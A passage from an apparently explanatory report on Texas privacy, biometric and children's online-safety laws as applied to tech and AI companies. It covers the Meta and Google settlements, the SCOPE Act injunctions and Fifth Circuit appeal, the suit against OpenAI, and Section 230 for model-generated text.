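Training on users' conversations would also be difficult to challenge. The TDPSA generally requires consent before a company uses personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it disclosed. However, the law also protects "internal research to develop, improve, or repair products", and an AI developer would argue that this covers training. The developer would still have to show that its use of the data was necessary and proportionate, which might be difficult if it kept every conversation indefinitely.

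Texas has no known lawsuit against DeepSeek or settlement with it. Even if the state sued and won, it could have trouble collecting a penalty from a company based in Hangzhou. The demands to Apple and Google may have been more useful, because both companies are subject to American courts and control access to the app on most phones.

### What the biometric law requires

The biometric law, section 503.001 of the Business and Commerce Code, covers retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and records of hand or face geometry. Before capturing one for a commercial purpose, a company must inform the person and get their consent. Unlike the similar law in Illinois, the Texas law doesn't require written consent, so a company can argue that a settings screen or a spoken prompt was enough.

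The limits on disclosure are stricter. A company may not sell, lease or disclose an identifier except to complete a transaction the person authorized, to comply with certain other laws, to answer a police warrant, or to identify someone who has disappeared or died, if that person had agreed. Outside these exceptions, a company may not sell an identifier even with the person's consent. It must protect identifiers at least as carefully as its other confidential information and destroy them within a reasonable time, normally no later than a year after it stops needing them. If an employer collects fingerprints for security, the need ends when the employee leaves.

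The TDPSA also covers biometric data, but its definition excludes data generated from photographs, video and audio recordings, so it would not cover most facial recognition. The biometric law has no such exclusion, and the state's two largest privacy settlements depended partly on that difference.

### The Meta and Google settlements

Texas sued Meta in February 2022, in the state's first case under the biometric law. The case concerned Tag Suggestions, which Facebook introduced about a decade earlier to help people label friends in photos. The software found each face in an uploaded photo, converted its features into a numerical template and compared the template with those already stored. If it found a match, it suggested a name.

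The state argued that each template was a record of face geometry and that Facebook had made the templates without proper notice or consent. These included templates of people who had never joined Facebook and could not have agreed to its terms. The state also claimed under the DTPA that the company had concealed what it was doing. Meta denied wrongdoing. It had already announced in November 2021 that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion templates.

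Meta settled in July 2024, shortly before trial, agreeing to pay $1.4 billion over five years. The agreement also set up a procedure for Meta to raise future biometric projects with the attorney general's office. The money went to the state, whereas Facebook's earlier $650 million settlement in Illinois, where individuals can sue, went to users and their lawyers.

The biometric case against Google, filed in October 2022, involved three products. Google Photos grouped pictures by face. The Nest Hub Max, a home display with a camera, could recognize the people in front of it, and Google Assistant could tell people apart by voice. Here too the state emphasized people who had never consented, such as a visitor who walks past the camera. Google answered that users could turn off the grouping in Photos, and that face and voice recognition on its devices were off by default.

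In separate DTPA claims, the state accused Google of tracking people's location after they had turned off a location setting, and of misleading them about how private its Incognito browsing mode was. Google won its jurisdiction appeal in January 2025. In its *Petition for Review* (2025), filed the next month, the Texas Attorney General's Office asked the Texas Supreme Court to review the decision. In May the parties settled all the claims for $1.375 billion. Google admitted nothing and said it did not have to change any products. Because the settlement was a single sum, it is difficult to say how much the biometric claims were worth.

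Both cases settled before trial, so no jury decided whether Facebook's or Google's disclosures amounted to notice, or whether a person's silence while a feature was running could count as consent. The settlements also left open what counts as a "commercial purpose", which the law doesn't define. A company could argue that a free photo-sorting tool doesn't have one. The size of the payments shows that both companies took the risk seriously, but the settlements don't give other courts an interpretation of the statute to follow.

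### AI training and Meta's glasses

TRAIGA changed the biometric law on 1 January 2026, mostly in AI developers' favor. It added an exemption for training AI, which is lost if someone uses the system to identify a specific individual, and another for AI used for security purposes, such as detecting fraud. If a company captures identifiers for training and later uses them for another commercial purpose, the rules on storage, destruction and penalties apply again.

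A company that trains an image generator on millions of faces is therefore probably safe from a biometric claim, and so is one that trains a voice-cloning model, since imitating a voice is different from identifying the speaker. Tag Suggestions would still be covered because its purpose was to put names to faces. It is less clear whether face grouping in Google Photos would be covered, because software can group similar faces without identifying the people.

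One change favors the public by barring companies from treating a photo's presence on the internet as notice and consent unless the person in the photo made it public. A photo posted by a friend, for example, doesn't count as consent to a face scan. This matters mainly for companies that build facial recognition from scraped photos, since the new exemption covers most other AI training.

House Bill 149 made a smaller change to the TDPSA. Companies that process data for another business must now help it secure personal data that an AI system collects, stores or processes.

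The May 2026 inquiry into Meta's AI glasses appears to rest on the DTPA, since it concerns possible misrepresentation and the biometric law gives the office no investigative power. A biometric claim would depend on what the glasses do, because recording a stranger's face on video isn't obviously a capture of face geometry. If the glasses analyzed the face to identify the stranger for the wearer, the claim would be much stronger and the training exemption would not protect Meta.

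## Enforcing the children's online law and what courts have blocked

The SCOPE Act is the only one of the four older laws that the legislature wrote specifically to protect children. The legislature had social media in mind, so it is unclear how far the Act applies to chatbots. Federal courts have blocked the rules on what children may see, but the state can still enforce the rules about ages, data and parents.

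### Which services the Act covers

Section 509.002 limits nearly all of the Act to services that let users do all three of the following: interact socially with each other, create a public or semi-public profile, and create or post content that other users can see. It also exempts small businesses, as the federal government defines them, which may exclude many startups that make companion chatbots.

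Larger AI companies could rely on a different exemption, for services that mainly provide news, sports, commerce or "content primarily generated or selected by the digital service provider", as long as any chat or comment features are incidental. The wording fits a newspaper with a comment section, but it might also fit a company whose model writes nearly everything the user reads.

Character.AI probably meets all three conditions. Users have profiles and publish characters that others can talk to, and the company added a social feed in August 2025. Before that, the first condition was more doubtful because people mostly talked to the software, not to each other. The company could still claim the exemption by arguing that its model generates the characters' replies, but the state would answer that users design the characters and that sharing them is central to the service. The state seems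 to have the better argument, at least since the feed appeared.

ChatGPT is a much harder case for the state. In an ordinary conversation, no other user is there to interact with or to see what the user writes. The state would have to point to secondary features. People can share a link to a conversation or publish a customized version of ChatGPT, and in November 2025 OpenAI introduced group chats, in which participants have profiles and can talk to each other. Group chats might satisfy the three conditions, which depend on what a service "allows" rather than how often people do it. But OpenAI could then claim the exemption, since ChatGPT mainly provides text generated by OpenAI's own model and most people use it alone.

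### The duties and their current status

Most of the Act's duties concern known minors. A user becomes a known minor by registering an age under 18, or when a parent tells the company the user's real age. The Act doesn't generally require companies to check the ages users register, so a 14-year-old who registers as 20 is not a known minor unless a parent reports the real age or the company learns it some other way.

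The table is current as of early December 2026. A parent whose identity the company has verified can relax the rules in section 509.052, for example by allowing purchases.

| Section | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 509.051 | Have users register an age before they create an account, and review later changes | In force |
| 509.052(1) | Collect only the data on a known minor that the service needs, and use it only for that purpose | In force |
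| 509.052(2)(A)–(C) | Don't let a known minor make purchases, share or sell their data, or collect their precise location | In force |
| 509.052(2)(D) | Don't show a known minor targeted advertising | Blocked since February 2025 |
| 509.053 | Filter out material that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, drug abuse, bullying or sexual exploitation, among other things | Blocked since August 2024 |
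| 509.054 | Give verified parents tools to control settings and limit time on the service | In force |
| 509.055 | Make a reasonable effort to stop advertisers from targeting known minors with products that are illegal for them | Blocked since February 2025 |
| 509.056(1) | Make a reasonable effort to keep algorithms from interfering with the filtering duty | Blocked since August 2024 |
| 509.056(2) | Explain how algorithms rank and promote content, and what personal data they use | In force |
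| 509.057 | Verify that every user is an adult if more than a third of the material is obscene or harmful to minors | Blocked since February 2025 |
| 509.101, 509.103 | Verify parents, and let them see and delete their child's data | In force |

### Why the district court blocked part of the Act

Two groups of plaintiffs challenged the Act in the federal district court for the Western District of Texas. *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (Douglas, 2026), an appeals court opinion that is no longer law, describes both cases in detail.

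Two trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice, sued first and asked the court to block the whole Act. On 30 August 2024, two days before the Act took effect, the court issued a preliminary injunction against the filtering duty and the related algorithm duty. It gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

The court blocked the filtering duty partly because it restricted speech based on its content. Such a law must survive strict scrutiny, which means it must serve a compelling purpose and restrict no more speech than necessary. The court found that the duty covered too much speech and also exempted too much. For example, a news site could show a teenager an article that a social network would have to hide. The court also found the duty too vague and held that Section 230 overrode it. But it refused to block the rest of the Act because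 the associations hadn't shown that a substantial share of the Act's applications were unconstitutional.

The second group consisted of Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, a 16-year-old known as M.F., an advertising agency, and Brandon Closson, who posts about living with bipolar disorder. On 7 February 2025, the court blocked the filtering rules again in their case, along with the rules on targeted advertising, unlawful advertising and age verification. The law firm Hunton reports that the court found that all of these rules failed strict scrutiny and that the filtering and unlawful advertising rules were also too vague. The students had also challenged the age registration rule, but the court did not block it because they hadn't shown that registering an age prevented anyone from speaking.

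The first injunction protects the members of the two associations, which include Google, Meta, X and the owners of Snapchat and Pinterest. The second protects the students and their fellow plaintiffs by stopping the attorney general from enforcing the rules against the platforms they use. Hunton describes this second injunction as a general ban on enforcement, so other companies benefit too. Texas might try to narrow it, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* in June 2025 that federal courts probably can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. An AI company that belongs to neither association is therefore less securely protected than Meta or Google.

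### The appeal

Texas appealed both orders to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. A three-judge panel ruled on 24 July 2026. Judge Dana Douglas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge James Ho dissented in part.

The panel upheld the first injunction 2 to 1, relying only on Section 230. Texas had argued that the Act punished companies for breaking a statute, whether or not a user's post had harmed anyone. Douglas looked instead at what the duty required and concluded that companies would have to monitor and remove other people's posts, which is the work of a publisher. Douglas added that if Texas were right, a state could avoid Section 230 by rewriting ordinary injury law as a list of statutory duties.

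Ho thought Section 230 did not apply because the Act regulates how companies choose and arrange posts, which Ho considered the companies' own speech. Ho compared a company to a library, which expresses itself by choosing books but doesn't speak through the words inside them. The US Supreme Court had already treated curation as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Ho objected to platforms calling curation their own speech when they want constitutional protection and someone else's when they face liability. Douglas answered that the same editorial decision could qualify for protection under both the First Amendment and Section 230.

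Ho's argument works well for a feed that recommends self-harm videos to a teenager. It is less convincing for section 509.053 as a whole, which requires companies to keep a list of forbidden material and block it from display. Doing so seems much closer to deciding what to publish.

All three judges agreed to lift the second injunction. Douglas reasoned that the students and their fellow plaintiffs lacked standing (the right to sue) to challenge the filtering rule and the two advertising rules. The Act regulates platforms, so these plaintiffs had to show a substantial risk that a platform would respond by restricting speech they wanted to share or receive. One of Closson's examples was a humorous video of a gorilla drinking beer, meant to warn people with bipolar disorder against a final binge. Douglas saw little evidence that a platform would read the Act as requiring it to hide such a post.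 A YouTube executive had said only that the company "may" need to filter too much. Douglas noted that the plaintiffs might be able to establish standing with better evidence.

The plaintiffs no longer opposed Texas's argument on age verification. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law for pornographic websites. It applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than strict scrutiny, because checking ages burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally.

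In August Texas asked the full court to rehear the case, adopting Ho's view that the law regulates companies' "own speech and expressive products", as quoted in MLex's *Texas asks US appeals court to revisit challenge to SCOPE Act* (2026). On 28 October a majority of the active judges voted to rehear the case en banc. Their order, the Fifth Circuit's *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton* (2026), vacated the July opinion and set no date for oral argument. Summer articles that say Section 230 overrides the filtering duty, or that the students lost, describe a ruling that no longer has legal force.

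The order doesn't mention the two injunctions, and no court is known to have stayed either, so Texas still can't enforce the blocked rules. The full court must receive new briefs before it hears argument, so it is very unlikely to rule before Johnson takes office in January. Johnson will replace Paxton as the defendant and could drop the appeal, which would leave both injunctions in place.

If the appeal continues, the age verification rule is the most likely to return, because the Supreme Court's decision still binds the Fifth Circuit. It applies even to services without social features, so it could cover a chatbot app that produces mostly sexual material. The advertising rules would return if the full court agreed with the panel on standing, since only the second injunction blocks them. The filtering duty would be harder to revive, because even if Ho's view of Section 230 prevailed, Texas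 would still have to overcome the district court's findings on free speech and vagueness, which the panel never reviewed.

### What the state enforced in the meantime

Texas brought its first SCOPE Act lawsuit against TikTok in October 2024, about a month after the law took effect. The Texas Tribune reported that the state accused the company of sharing and selling minors' personal information without parental approval, and that TikTok denied this within hours. Kelley Drye's *Texas AG Sues TikTok in First Lawsuit Brought Under SCOPE Act* describes another claim, about tools for parents to control privacy and account settings. Neither claim depends on a blocked rule, and Douglas wrote in a footnote that the suit didn't involve any of the requirements at issue in the appeal.

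In December 2024 the office announced that it was investigating Character.AI and fourteen other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, under the SCOPE Act and the TDPSA. It cited the SCOPE Act's limits on sharing minors' data and its requirement that companies provide parental tools. The inclusion of Character.AI shows that the office thought the Act could apply to a chatbot platform well before it sued OpenAI. The office is not known to have sued Character.AI under the SCOPE Act, so no court has tested that view.

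The office was less careful about the blocked rules in 2026. Its February petition against Snapchat's owner, Texas Attorney General's *State of Texas v. Snap, Inc* (2026), opens by citing sections 509.051 to 509.059, a range that includes every blocked rule. But the specific allegations The Dallas Express reported concern the rules on parent verification and data sharing, which the state may still enforce.

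In May the state sued Discord and, according to Crowell & Moring, asked for an order requiring age verification under the SCOPE Act. Only section 509.057 of the Act requires users to prove their age. That section is blocked, and it applies only to services where more than a third of the material is obscene or harmful. The rule still in force requires users only to register an age. Discord replied that about 80% of its users are adults and that it requires users to be at least 13, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

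### The count against OpenAI

The SCOPE Act count against OpenAI has a similar problem. According to the petition, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT's free version has "no gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever". Texas says the paid version asks for an age but doesn't check it. If the Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI would violate it by letting someone open a free account without registering an age, but not by accepting an unverified age on a paid account. The registration rule also applies only when someone creates an account, so it wouldn't cover people who use ChatGPT without signing in.

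OpenAI can dispute the word "whatsoever", because in January 2026 it began using software to estimate which account holders are under 18. That defense is risky because Texas could argue that a user becomes a known minor once the software flags them. OpenAI would reply that an estimate isn't knowledge. The statute doesn't settle the question, which matters to any company that uses AI to estimate ages.

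The allegations about parents are stronger. Texas says that OpenAI neither asks for nor verifies information about a supposed parent's identity or relationship to a child. The Act requires a commercially reasonable check of both. ChatGPT has had parental controls since September 2025, but they link two accounts through an invitation, which doesn't establish that one user is the other's parent. Texas also says the controls don't give parents enough power to supervise their children's use and privacy settings, according to Radar Digital's *Texas sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT risks* (2026).

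This count depends on whether the Act covers ChatGPT. The published accounts of the petition describe the duties OpenAI allegedly neglected, but not how Texas thinks ChatGPT meets the three conditions. OpenAI has good reason to raise the issue early, since winning on it would end this count without a trial over its parental controls, though the DTPA count would continue.

The state also wants a court to stop ChatGPT from giving tips on suicide and eating disorders (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). The blocked filtering rule lists both topics. Texas can ask for this order under the DTPA instead, but it must then connect the order to a deception. OpenAI says it has worked with experts to reduce risks and wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026, *Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*).

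### Section 230 and text written by a model

The SCOPE Act rulings concerned posts by users, and the courts did not decide whether Section 230 protects a company when its own model generates the harmful text.

Section 230 applies only to information provided by "another information content provider". The law defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. When ChatGPT writes an answer about mixing drugs, no other person has written it, and OpenAI appears at least partly responsible because it built and runs the system. During arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not cover AI-generated text, but the Supreme Court resolved the case without deciding what the law covers.

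A company could respond that the user's prompt shaped the answer and that the model learned from text by other people. This argument is strongest when a chatbot reproduces a passage from a website, much as a search engine does, and much weaker when the model gives personal advice that appears nowhere else. On Character.AI, text written by users can appear alongside text generated by the model. If a user writes a description that calls a character a licensed psychologist, Section 230 may well protect the company from liability for the description. If the model then invents a license number in conversation, the company has a much weaker claim to protection.

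Neither judge's reasoning in the July ruling would help an AI company much. Under Ho's approach, a company responsible for arranging other people's words would surely be responsible for words its own model generates. Douglas asked whether a duty would force a company to monitor third-party content, and a duty to control the model's own answers generally would not. A company might have more success with a First Amendment defense, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death.

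Section 230 matters less to the SCOPE Act count against OpenAI than to the DTPA count, because registering ages and verifying parents don't involve judging anyone's content. To get around Section 230, Texas would argue that OpenAI generates ChatGPT's answers. But the SCOPE Act exempts services that mainly offer content generated by the provider, so that argument would also help OpenAI argue that the Act doesn't apply to ChatGPT.
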